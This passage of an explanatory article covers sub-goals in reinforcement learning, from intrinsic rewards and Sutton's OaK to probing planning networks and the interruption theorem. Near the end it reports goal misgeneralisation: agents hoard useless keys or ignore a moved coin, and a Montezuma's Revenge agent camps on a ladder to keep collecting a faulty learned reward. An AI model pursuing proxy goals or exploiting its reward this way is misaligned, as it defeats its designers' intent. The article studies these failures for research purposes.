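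Unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, this internal reward changes which policy is best. That helps because the agent can't find or carry out the policy that would be best for the designer. Some of these rewards also carry over to new environments. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded the bird for avoiding places where its predictions were poor. With the same rounded weights, the bird came close to the best possible score in two environments with different obstacles.

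The agent chose none of these rewards. The designers searched for them and selected the best one by their own measure. Testing thousands of candidates is impractical for larger agents. According to *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, later methods adjust the internal reward using gradients, much as MODAC does for the sub-goal rewards of its options.

### OaK: sub-goals without end

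An agent that keeps working for years would need new sub-goals long after its designers had stopped supplying them. Richard Sutton's OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge", is a proposal for such an agent. It developed from a cycle of features, options and knowledge that Sutton, in *The FOAK Cycle for Model-based Life-long Learning*, described as an endless supply of problems and solutions, each leading to the other. The agent has one fixed reward throughout. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract of a talk by Sutton that a research institute in Alberta published, lists five steps, which would go roughly like this in the building:

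1. The agent constructs a feature of its situation, such as "has the key".
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, for example that fetching the key takes four steps and costs nothing.
5. It plans with the model, along with the models of its other options.

The agent can then combine old features into new ones, such as "has the key and is at the door", and repeat the process. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton compared this to a baby moving from toy to toy. "In no way are all possible sub-problems built in," he said, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). However, the reward and the rule that turns a feature into a subtask are built in.

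In their work on reward-respecting subtasks, Sutton, Machado and colleagues implemented the middle of the cycle in small grids, going from given features to subtasks, options, models and planning. They said that adding the first step, constructing the features, would turn their method into OaK. They also wanted the results of planning to influence which features the agent uses, so that it would keep the sub-goals that proved useful. This would need methods for directing the planner's attention that they described as "yet to be invented".

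OaK's largest gap is continual learning. Every part of it has to keep learning for as long as the agent runs, but ordinary neural networks tend to forget old skills or gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Sutton said at MIT, "We don't have it yet," and gave this as the main reason he had no large-scale examples to show. But on a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called forgetting "totally curable". *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he had started Oak Lab, which hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts. OaK is still a research plan, and there is no evidence about what sub-goals an agent would create after thousands of passes through the cycle.

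### An agent that selects its own reward function

Gershman goes further than OaK by dropping the fixed task reward. His agent selects a goal state g, receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, learns to reach g in the usual way, and then selects another goal. If it selected goals simply for their high value, it would keep picking the nearest easy one.

He proposes that the agent should look for goals that will turn out better than it expects. When an agent learns values, each step produces a prediction error δ, the difference between what the agent expected and what it got, including its estimate for the next state. The expected prediction error of a goal is the discounted sum of these errors:

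U(s) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V(s) − V̂(s)

V is the value the agent will actually achieve for that goal, and V̂ is its current estimate. The terms in between cancel, just as they did for potential-based shaping. Here is how four goals might compare:

| Goal | Value the agent will achieve | Its estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key, which it has mastered | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
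| The window, which it is starting to learn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The roof, which it can't reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A high shelf, which it overrates | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The agent would pick the window, then stop picking it once it had learned the way there. Making every state rewarding wouldn't help an agent that selects its own rewards, because its estimates would rise too and the errors would go to zero.

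The agent has to predict the 0.3 improvement in advance, which is difficult. If its estimate of 0.2 already reflected everything it knew about the window, it would have no reason to expect 0.5, so it needs a separate way to predict how much it will improve. Gershman's derivation holds the estimate fixed while the agent pursues the goal, and he says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm. His supporting evidence comes mostly from psychology. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, for example, most young children told to get a pencil took one that was easy to reach, while those invited to play tended to go for one they had to jump for. This fits a preference for goals with something left to learn, but it also fits other explanations, such as that children enjoy jumping.

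Gershman contrasts his proposal with options, which he says require a single reward function whichever option the agent picks. That is true of options as Sutton, Precup and Singh defined them, but HIRO's worker already gets a different reward for every target. The more important difference is that HIRO's manager is judged by a task reward, while Gershman's agent is judged only by expected prediction error. For the same reason, he doesn't consider a method truly subjective if it learns a reward function but evaluates it by task performance, and by that test MODAC's sub-goal rewards wouldn't qualify.

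Even so, someone has to decide that the agent should pursue prediction error and which states can be goals. Gershman acknowledges that any agent of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary one by including the current goal and the agent's own estimates in the state. Described that way, the agent has a single fixed reward, and whether it still chooses its goals depends on what choosing requires.

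## Whether an agent represents its sub-goals

HIRO's worker receives its sub-goal as an input, so we know where the sub-goal is represented. A flat agent has no such input, so it isn't obvious where to look for one. If the agent always walks to the key before the door, it may represent getting the key as a sub-goal, or it may have only learned which move to make on each square.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) points out that researchers often call a state a sub-goal because its value is high. This loose usage makes it easy to miss the difference between a state with a high value and a state the agent aims at. By that standard, the square next to the treasure, with a value of 1.000, is a better sub-goal than having the key, with a value of 0.590, and every square on the route qualifies to some degree. To find out whether the agent aims at the key,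 researchers have to change the agent's goal, examine its internal activity, or both.

### Devaluing the outcome

Moving the water in a rat's maze helps to tell goals from habits. It is an example of outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes an outcome worthless and checks whether the animal stops working for it before it has had much chance to relearn.

*Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* (Botvinick, Niv and Barto, 2009) describes a proposal that habits correspond to reinforcement learning with stored values, like the table in Q-learning, and planning corresponds to reinforcement learning that looks ahead with a model. Suppose someone removes the treasure from the building after training. With α = 1, the Q-learning agent finds nothing on its next trip and corrects only its estimate for the last step. Its estimate at the start is still 0.387. Each further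 trip carries the correction back by one step, so the agent sets out for the key ten times before that estimate reaches 0. An agent that plans with models of the three options changes a single number, the reward part of "reach treasure", from 0.810 to 0. When it plans again, it calculates a value of 0 at the start and has no reason to fetch the key.

An agent that passes this test fetches the key because of what it expects to find afterwards. It may not represent fetching the key as a unit, since a flat agent that plans one primitive action at a time would also pass. An agent could also represent a sub-goal and still fail. HIRO's worker has an explicit target at every step, but HIRO would probably fail because its manager relies on stored values and would keep setting the old targets for a while.

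Goals should also combine. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat knows one route that collects a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals and then works out a route, it gets all three. An agent that can reach familiar sub-goals in a new order has therefore learned more than a fixed route, but its behaviour still doesn't show what else it has learned.

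### Reading a plan from a network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no options, no sub-goals and no model of the game. Its network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and runs through them three times before each move.

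The researchers asked whether these numbers contain the agent's future moves. They labelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it wouldn't do so again. A second set of labels recorded how the agent would next step onto the square. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that give each label k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of numbers at one square, wₖ is the list of learned weights for label k, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Suppose g had only two entries, 2 and 0.5, and the weights were (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 2) for "down". "Right" would score 2 and "down" would score 1, so the probe would predict a push to the right.

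A probe can succeed even if the agent has no representation of what it is about to do. In the building, an agent that always fetches the key first is going for the key whenever it doesn't have it, and a probe could learn this rule from the state alone. Bush and colleagues therefore trained other probes on the raw board, and these did far worse than the probes on the network's activity. This suggests the network had already computed something that the simple probes could not compute from the board.

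The predictions across the board formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths also changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the network replaced a box's short route, which was blocked, with a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate. A stored list of moves for each position would not explain why the extra time helped.

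### Changing the plan

Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. To test whether the agent used its plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. They added the weights for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. In the two-number example, adding the weights for "down" changes g from (2, 0.5) to (2, 2.5), so "down" scores 5 and "right" still scores 2.

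The researchers used 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, learned weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, learned weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
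| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights sometimes worked for the agent's own route, and their success varied greatly between sets. The third-layer result for boxes is the most convincing, because random weights almost never sent a box along the longer route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same design and could read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square generally meant that the agent or a box would later move from that square in a particular direction. The researchers erased what the path channels carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current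 board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased only partly explains the difference.

Some path channels store moves that are many steps away. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second box's move well before the first box arrives. Once the first box has gone, the move appears in a short-term channel. The network can therefore store a later stage of its solution while it carries out an earlier one.

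Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how often they could make the agent take a different action by changing particular channels:

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Activity picked out by a probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Activity picked out by a probe for the agent | 20.7% |

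The probes did worse because they gave some weight to channels that only happened to correlate with the plan. The channels in the top row contain only the next move, and changing them worked almost every time, so control over an agent's next action is not evidence of a sub-goal. Bush and colleagues' test is more informative because they changed something about a later stage and saw the agent's whole route change.

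The network plans by extending paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to values. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the numbers don't get weaker as a path gets longer. The network usually picks the shorter path only because it is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

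They conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The evidence that it plans is strong, but the evidence for sub-goals is less direct, because the plan consists of moves that lead to targets the game displays on the board. An intermediate condition comparable to getting the key might be "first clear this box out of the corridor". The path channels could contain all the moves for clearing the box even if nothing in the network represents the cleared corridor as a result to achieve.

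Sokoban also suits this kind of network, whose layers have the same layout as the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four other trained networks, but they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent in a generic environment can learn to plan.

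### Sub-goals inside sequence models

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for sub-goals in autoregressive models. These networks learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model does with text. Here the sequences recorded what expert agents saw and did as they visited coloured places in a set order. Some agents moved around a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the places the experts were heading to.

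In the grid, training the model to predict one action at a time led it to represent the expert's current sub-goal, which lasted for many actions. Linear probes could decode this sub-goal from the model's activity. The probes spread their probability over several sub-goals at first, then concentrated it on the right one as the expert took more steps.

The researchers then used sub-goals to control the model. For each one, they learned a table of numbers U and added its effect to the model's activity e at one layer:

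e ← e + Ue

The researchers kept the model fixed. With the "go to blue" table switched on, it produced actions that led to blue. When they switched tables on in the right order, the model had a high success rate on tasks with more stages than any in the training data, arranged in new orders. Abel and Ho would expect this of goals, because the parts combine into new behaviour that still makes sense.

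Probes could read the sub-goal from the middle of the network through to the end, but control worked best in the middle, presumably because later layers had begun to turn the sub-goal into particular movements. A probe's success at a given layer is therefore a poor guide to where the sub-goal affects the agent's behavior.

The researchers had to supply labels to learn these tables. In the next experiment they dropped the labels and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the tables from a short code z. At each step, the metacontroller either keeps its code or replaces it with a new candidate z̃:

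zₜ = βz̃ₜ + (1 − β)zₜ₋₁

When β is 0 the old code stays, and when β is 1 the new code replaces it. Training rewarded accurate prediction of the expert's actions and penalised the metacontroller for passing on too much information, but included no direct penalty for switching. Even so, β stayed near 0 most of the time and rose to about 1 when the expert changed sub-goals. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting division into stages "essentially perfect". Individual codes corresponded to behaviour such as going to the blue place, and they still worked in new layouts.

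These codes also made reinforcement learning much easier. The researchers set longer tasks with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. A model that picked one action at a time had about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and further training on the reward failed. An agent that picked codes instead learned to succeed in most attempts. To illustrate why, suppose a task needs 40 correct moves and each has a probability of 0.7. The chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 1.6 million. If the same task needs four correct choices among eight sub-goals, the chance of getting them all right at random is 1 in 4,096.

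It is less clear whose sub-goals these are. The model learned to predict agents that were heading for coloured places, so its activity may represent a belief about another agent's goal rather than a goal of its own. But when researchers change this activity, the model's own actions change accordingly, which counts against that reading. The experts' behaviour also had stages because the researchers designed the tasks that way. The experiment therefore shows that a flat network can pick up sub-goals from behaviour that already contains them, but not that a flat agent would develop them from a single task reward. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because their setting was so controlled, and they leave larger models and tasks to future work.

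### Targets that nobody can name

In a hierarchical agent, the manager's target is easy to find because the designers gave it a specific place in the architecture, and changing it changes what the worker does. But it may still be impossible to say what the target represents. A person can interpret HIRO's targets, which are positions and joint angles, but a direction set by the manager in FeUdal Networks need not correspond to anything like a key or a door. Director's targets would be just as hard to interpret without its decoder.

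Kobayashi and colleagues produced an explicit code that didn't correspond to sub-goals. In one version of their system, they trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together, instead of training the model first and then freezing it. The system still met its training objective, but for most settings of the information penalty, the metacontroller switched once, at the very beginning, and kept the same code to the end. The code had the same place in the design and the same kind of influence on the model, but it no longer divided the task into stages, and reinforcement learning with these codes almost never succeeded.

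A target can be a sub-goal even if it has no name. In FeUdal Networks, the worker gets a bonus for moving in the direction set by the manager, so its success can be measured even if no one can describe that direction in words. However, a code that stays the same for a whole episode is not a sub-goal, because it doesn't specify an intermediate result.

### Written plans

A language model acting as an agent may write "first I'll get the key" before it does anything. Anyone can read this sub-goal, but people have written many plans like it, and a model could have learned to produce sensible plans and sensible actions without the plans having much influence on the actions.

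The test is much the same as in Sokoban. Researchers could change "key" to "window" in the written plan, leave everything else as it was, and let the model continue. If the model now goes to the window, the plan was directing it. If it still goes to the key, something else was directing it, and the plan was at best an accurate report. One test would not show whether this holds for every plan the model writes. The model might follow its plan closely on a long task, where it needs the text to keep track of its progress, and ignore it on a task it could do without writing anything.

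Models can also have plans that they don't write down, so a written plan can leave out something that shapes the output. Kobayashi and colleagues consider a study by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compelling evidence of planning inside language models that were writing rhyming poems. They also cite earlier work in which a model's internal activity partly predicted the next four pieces of text. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the poem study's explanations hold only for the prompts it examined, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

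### Moving the sub-goal but not the goal

None of these tests checks whether an agent evaluates its progress towards the sub-goal separately from its progress on the task. One way to do that is to move the sub-goal while keeping the whole journey the same length. Suppose that, as the agent sets out, someone moves the key to another spot from which the entire route still takes ten steps:

| Where the key is | Steps to the key | Steps from key to treasure | Task value | Sub-goal value |
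|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original place | 4 | 6 | 0.387 | 0.729 |
| Nearer | 2 | 8 | 0.387 | 0.900 |
| Further away | 6 | 4 | 0.387 | 0.590 |

If the agent tracks only task value and knows the new route, moving the key makes no difference to it. If it also has a "fetch key" option with a sub-goal reward of 1, the option's value rises by 0.171 when the key moves nearer and falls by 0.139 when it moves away. These changes are prediction errors for the sub-goal, and they occur without a prediction error for the task.

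Researchers can look for such errors in the human brain. Neuroscientists already had evidence that the chemical messenger dopamine carries prediction errors for ordinary rewards. Botvinick and colleagues then worked out what else a brain would need to use options. It would have to track which option is running, a function they linked to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. It would need a policy for each option, which they placed in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in habits. It would also need separate values for each option, and they proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, holds these.

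Some of the evidence was suggestive because it showed brain activity that reflected more than the current movement or sight. In rats, different neurons in the striatum fired for the same grooming movement depending on whether the rat made it alone or as part of a longer sequence. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews similar results. Neurons in one movement area responded differently to the same grasp depending on whether its purpose was to eat the object or to put it somewhere. When monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of the same moving dots, activity in their prefrontal cortex depended on which judgement they were making. But Botvinick and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that there was only indirect evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents the separate stages of a task.

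They also asked whether brain areas that respond to reward become active when a person reaches a sub-goal. A negative answer would not have ruled out hierarchy in the brain, because some hierarchical methods, such as the option-critic, have no sub-goal reward.

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues looked for such a response in 2011. People had to collect a package and then deliver it, and the package sometimes jumped to a new place on the way. Any jump is surprising, so the useful comparison is between jumps that bring the package nearer and jumps that take it further away. *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* describes a second kind of experiment, in which people make choices at two levels and researchers look for separate error signals at the same moment. According to *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, brain imaging by Ribas-Fernandes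 and colleagues and by Diuk and colleagues supports prediction errors at both the goal and the sub-goal level. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* likewise adds errors for sub-goals to errors for reward.

This is better evidence of a sub-goal with its own measure of success than anything from the Sokoban networks, where researchers found plans but no separate score for completing a stage. It is weaker in another way, because the experimenters did not alter the brain response that accompanies progress towards the package to see whether people then behaved differently. Bush and colleagues did run that kind of test on their agent. The instructions also told people to collect the package, so they did not have to come up with the sub-goal themselves.

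## Keeping to a sub-goal and giving it up

Suppose the agent in the building is two steps short of the key when the door opens by itself. The treasure is now 4 steps away. Reaching it by way of the key takes 8 steps, so the current plan is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. Going straight to the treasure is worth 0.9³, or about 0.729. An agent that runs every option to its end will still walk on to the key, because "fetch key" ends only when the agent has it.

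### When switching pays

Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that such an agent can do better without any further training. It may drop its option at any step where continuing is worth less than choosing afresh:

Q(s, o) < V(s)

According to the interruption theorem, an agent that follows this rule has an expected return from every state at least as high as that of an agent that runs its options to the end. The expected return is strictly higher from any state where the agent has some chance of interrupting an option.

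To see why, imagine an agent that interrupts once and then goes back to behaving as before. When it interrupts, the expected value from that state rises from Q(s, o) to V(s), or from 0.478 to 0.729 in the building, and nothing before that moment changes. The same reasoning applies to each later option, so interrupting every time can't hurt either. The agent gains from whichever interruptions it makes, even if it doesn't check every state.

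Sutton and colleagues tried the rule on an agent crossing an open area with seven landmarks. Each option led straight to one landmark, and the last landmark was the goal. The agent took 600 steps when it ran each option to its end. With interruption, it turned towards the next landmark before reaching the current one and took 474 steps. The best route took 425. In a second test, the agent had to move a weight from one resting position to another, using one option that stopped the weight halfway and one that stopped it at the end. Interruption reduced the time from over 200 steps to 121, because the weight no longer had to come to rest at the halfway point.

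An agent could even choose again at every step, so that no option ran for more than one step. The options would still be useful, because planning with them can produce the values much faster than planning with primitive actions. A sub-goal can therefore help an agent work out what to do even if the agent never commits to it. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the interruption rule to agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

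The theorem assumes that the agent's values are correct, which is a demanding assumption in the open-door example. The state has to record that the door is open, and the agent needs a good estimate of the value of "door open, no key", a situation it may never have encountered. A planner could recalculate that value, but an agent with a table of stored values might have no useful entry for it. The agent also needs something to switch to. If "reach treasure" can start only on the far side of the door, and the agent can't choose primitive actions directly, it has to carry on to the key.

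The rule can reduce the return when the agent's value estimates are wrong. Suppose the door is still locked and the agent briefly overestimates the value of another route. It takes one step that way, corrects its estimate and turns back. The two wasted steps reduce its return from 0.478 to 0.387, and an agent with noisy estimates might do this repeatedly.

### The cost of choosing again

The theorem counts only the task reward, but choosing also takes time and computation. For an agent that plans with models or runs a large neural network, the amount can be considerable. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Jean Harb and colleagues call this the deliberation cost. They assume that following an option costs almost nothing once the agent has chosen it, and they charge the agent each time it ends one option and chooses again. Training then maximises

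J = E[Q(s, o) − ηD(s, o)]

Here Q is the expected task return, D is the expected discounted number of switches, η is the price of one switch, and the average is over the states and options in which the agent might start. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.02, the penalty per step is 0.02 for an option that always ends after one step. For an option that continues with probability 0.9, it is 0.0038, about a fifth as much.

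Charging for switches has the same effect as the margin that Bacon and colleagues added to the option-critic's termination gradient. Dropping an option now pays only if it gains more than η. If we ignore the cost of later switches, the agent two steps short of the key would decide as follows:

| What happens | Continue | Switch | Gain | With η = 0 | With η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door opens | 0.478 | 0.729 | 0.251 | Switches | Switches |
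| A shortcut saves one step | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.053 | Switches | Continues |
| Another route looks better by mistake | 0.478 | 0.490 | 0.012 | Switches | Continues |

The margin makes the agent miss a small improvement, but it also protects the agent from small errors in its estimates.

Harb and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games. Without a deliberation cost, the options soon came to end at every step, the same collapse seen in the option-critic. With a deliberation cost, an agent playing *Amidar*, a game of moving along a grid of paths, kept its options for long stretches and ended them mainly at intersections. Scores also improved, although they didn't include the penalty for switching. In the version that counted only the immediate penalty for a switch, a deliberation cost of 0.02 raised the score from 512 to 880 on *Amidar* and from 2,625 to 20,100 on *Hero*. Part of the gain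 may have come from better exploration, which Klissarov and colleagues also describe as a benefit of keeping to an option.

These scores are only modest evidence, because they varied erratically with the size of the penalty, and one setting scored 0 on *Hero*. A well-known flat agent also had higher published scores than the 0.02 version on three of the four games, though its games started under different conditions.

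An agent trying to save on deliberation seems to need that same deliberation to know whether switching sub-goals is worthwhile. The option-critic avoids this by learning a termination function, which quickly estimates at each step whether this is a good place to choose again. But the estimate depends on what happened in training. An agent that has learned to stop at intersections may well keep going in the middle of a corridor when a door opens by itself for the first time.

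### Intentions that stay settled

The philosopher Michael Bratman made a similar argument about people in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. People have limited time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate their actions over time and with other people. They therefore settle some questions in advance by forming intentions, and don't reopen them without a reason. Someone who has decided to take the eight o'clock train can buy a ticket and ask a friend to meet her, but neither would be much use if she kept reconsidering the trip.

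Like an intention, an option that runs to its end settles what the agent will do for a while, and for much the same reason. *When Waiting is not an Option* also makes a version of the point about other people. One agent can tell another which option it is running without listing every move, and longer options make the message shorter. But on Bratman's account, a person who intends to fetch the key also works out how to do it and rules out conflicting plans. An option usually comes with its policy already learned, and nothing in its definition makes the agent check the option against its other plans.

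*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a paper for a 2026 conference on philosophy and psychology, uses reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman. It attributes to him the claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it shifts a person's reasoning from ends to means. The paper proposes instead that planning means simulating future decisions with a model of the environment. On this view, people compare possible ends by simulating the means of reaching them, so they choose ends and means together. The paper's evidence comes from experiments in which people's first choice affects which choices they get next. Their first choices reflect the likely second-stage choices and what those are worth.

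This is good evidence that people look ahead before they choose, but weaker evidence against stable intentions, because Bratman's claim about stability concerns what people do after choosing. Options also let a planner choose an end before settling the details. A planner that has a model of "fetch key" can select that option without simulating individual moves. The paper mentions options as bundles of small actions that enter the simulation, but a planner that uses them has separated the choice of an end from some of the choice of means.

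### Putting off a chore

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, written for the same conference, supports Bratman's view. Its example is a person who must do something unpleasant before Friday. She can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the longer she waits, the greater the risk that something will prevent her from doing it. Psychological studies show that people in such situations can plan to act early in the week and then do so. The paper argues that current reinforcement-learning models can't explain this.

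Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Let the chore cost 3 on the day she does it and bring a reward of 10 on Friday. The discount is 0.9 per day, and each day of delay carries a 10% risk that the chore becomes impossible. On Monday, doing it at once is worth −3 + 0.9⁴ × 10, or 3.56, and planning to do it on Tuesday is worth 3.47. An agent with these values does the chore on Monday. Now suppose that the cost feels like 4 whenever the chore is due today, but still like 3 when it is due tomorrow:

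| Day | Value of doing it today | Value of planning to do it tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.56 | 3.47 |
| Tuesday | 3.29 | 4.13 |
| Wednesday | 4.10 | 4.86 |
| Thursday | 5.00 | 0 |

The agent now puts the chore off until Thursday, and there is a 27% chance that it never gets done.

The paper considers three explanations of how a reinforcement-learning agent could act early. The first is that people's actions reveal their true preferences, so anyone who does the chore on Monday didn't mind it that much. This removes the temptation instead of explaining how the person resisted it. The second is that the agent calculates the growing risk of delay and adopts a policy for controlling its own decisions. That risk makes Monday the best day in the first calculation, but it isn't enough to make the agent act when the day comes and the chore seems worse. The third is that the agent simulates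 acting early, stores predictions of what would follow, and joins the whole sequence into a single unit.

The paper finds all three unsatisfactory because it takes these models to assume that every decision is about what to do right now and that memory only supplies information, such as facts about the world and records of past events. On Bratman's account, a person can decide on a later action, and memory then has to preserve the commitment as well. The paper calls such intentions "sticky" because the person doesn't re-evaluate them at each new opportunity.

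Options solve part of this problem. An agent that runs each option to its end doesn't choose a new one at every step. It has to store the identity of the current option, which is neither a fact about the world nor a record of a past event. On Sunday it could start an option to wait until Monday morning and then do the chore, and on Monday it would act without comparing 2.56 with 3.47.

But an agent that can't stop would also do the chore after someone had cancelled it. A person who resists temptation would normally drop a cancelled chore. Three rules for ending the option lead to different behaviour on Monday:

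| Rule | The chore feels worse than expected | Someone cancels the chore |
|---|---|---|
| Always run the option to its end | Does it | Does it |
| Switch for any gain | Puts it off | Drops it |
| Switch only for a gain above 2 | Does it | Drops it |

Putting the chore off appears to gain 0.91, while dropping a cancelled chore saves 4, so with any margin between these numbers the agent keeps the unpleasant chore and drops the cancelled one. This depends on the sizes involved, because a stronger temptation could exceed the margin, and dropping a cancelled chore might not if it saved only 1. People seem to respond to the kind of reason as well as its size, since a cancellation is new information, whereas they already knew the chore was unpleasant.

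A termination function can reflect that difference. It could end the option only when the chore is done or cancelled, however unpleasant the chore feels. Training could favour such a function if it scored the agent by the real penalty of 3, because doing the chore on Monday is then worth 3.56 and leaving it until Thursday is worth 3.19. So options can supply the kind of memory the paper finds missing, and training could in principle teach an agent when to keep a commitment.

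The philosopher Richard Holton, whom the paper also draws on, argues that strength of will consists largely in not reconsidering. One could object that this agent avoids temptation instead of resisting it, because it never considers the alternative, but on Holton's account that difference may be smaller than it seems.

All of this is consistent with the interruption theorem. If the agent's values were correct and didn't shift when the time came to act, switching whenever that looked better could never lower the return, and keeping to a sub-goal would be useful only for saving computation.

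### Keys that open nothing

An agent can also persist when persistence has no benefit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a flat agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up keys by touching them, and touching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. The agent received a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 mazes, the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

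The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying, while chests remained closed. Its average return was much lower than in training.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly. In their best-known example, an agent learned to run through a video-game level to a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward function was correct in both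 experiments, so neither agent was exploiting a mistake in it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar result that did come from a faulty reward. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent played *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function that gave reward at points where the real reward was only expected to come later. The agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. It stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because it could keep collecting the learned reward there, while finishing the level would have ended the game.

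### Why the agent kept collecting

Langosco and colleagues describe what their agent learned as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that it learned this because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest, and the two went together in training. They present this description as a hypothesis, and other hypotheses fit some of the same behaviour.

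The agent may not have learned to tell when it had enough keys. That would have required comparing the number of keys with the number of chests, which it had no reason to do in any training maze. An agent that pursued only chests but couldn't make this comparison would also collect too many keys. With a discount of 0.999, a delay of 100 steps reduced the value of a chest by only about 10%, so such an agent would have had little reason to open the chests before collecting more keys.

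The network may instead have learned to move towards anything that looks like a key. This explains the attempts to reach the inventory better than a miscount does, because the agent already had the keys in it. It would also make the behaviour less like pursuing a sub-goal and more like a reflex.

The researchers meant their formal definition to help with such questions. It compares how probable the agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward function with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule that reacts to its surroundings. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. A path that led reliably to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path with a lot of random movement had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and they didn't apply it to the keys and chests.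 *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition requires a low reward but doesn't specify how low. This matters for an agent that wastes time on keys but still opens some of the chests.

The coin experiment also shows why an agent of this type doesn't correct itself. The agent has an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates values during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic rated highest. The actor picks moves without using the critic's values, so nothing in the agent compares continuing with stopping, and the interruption rule can't be applied.

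### Training an agent to stop

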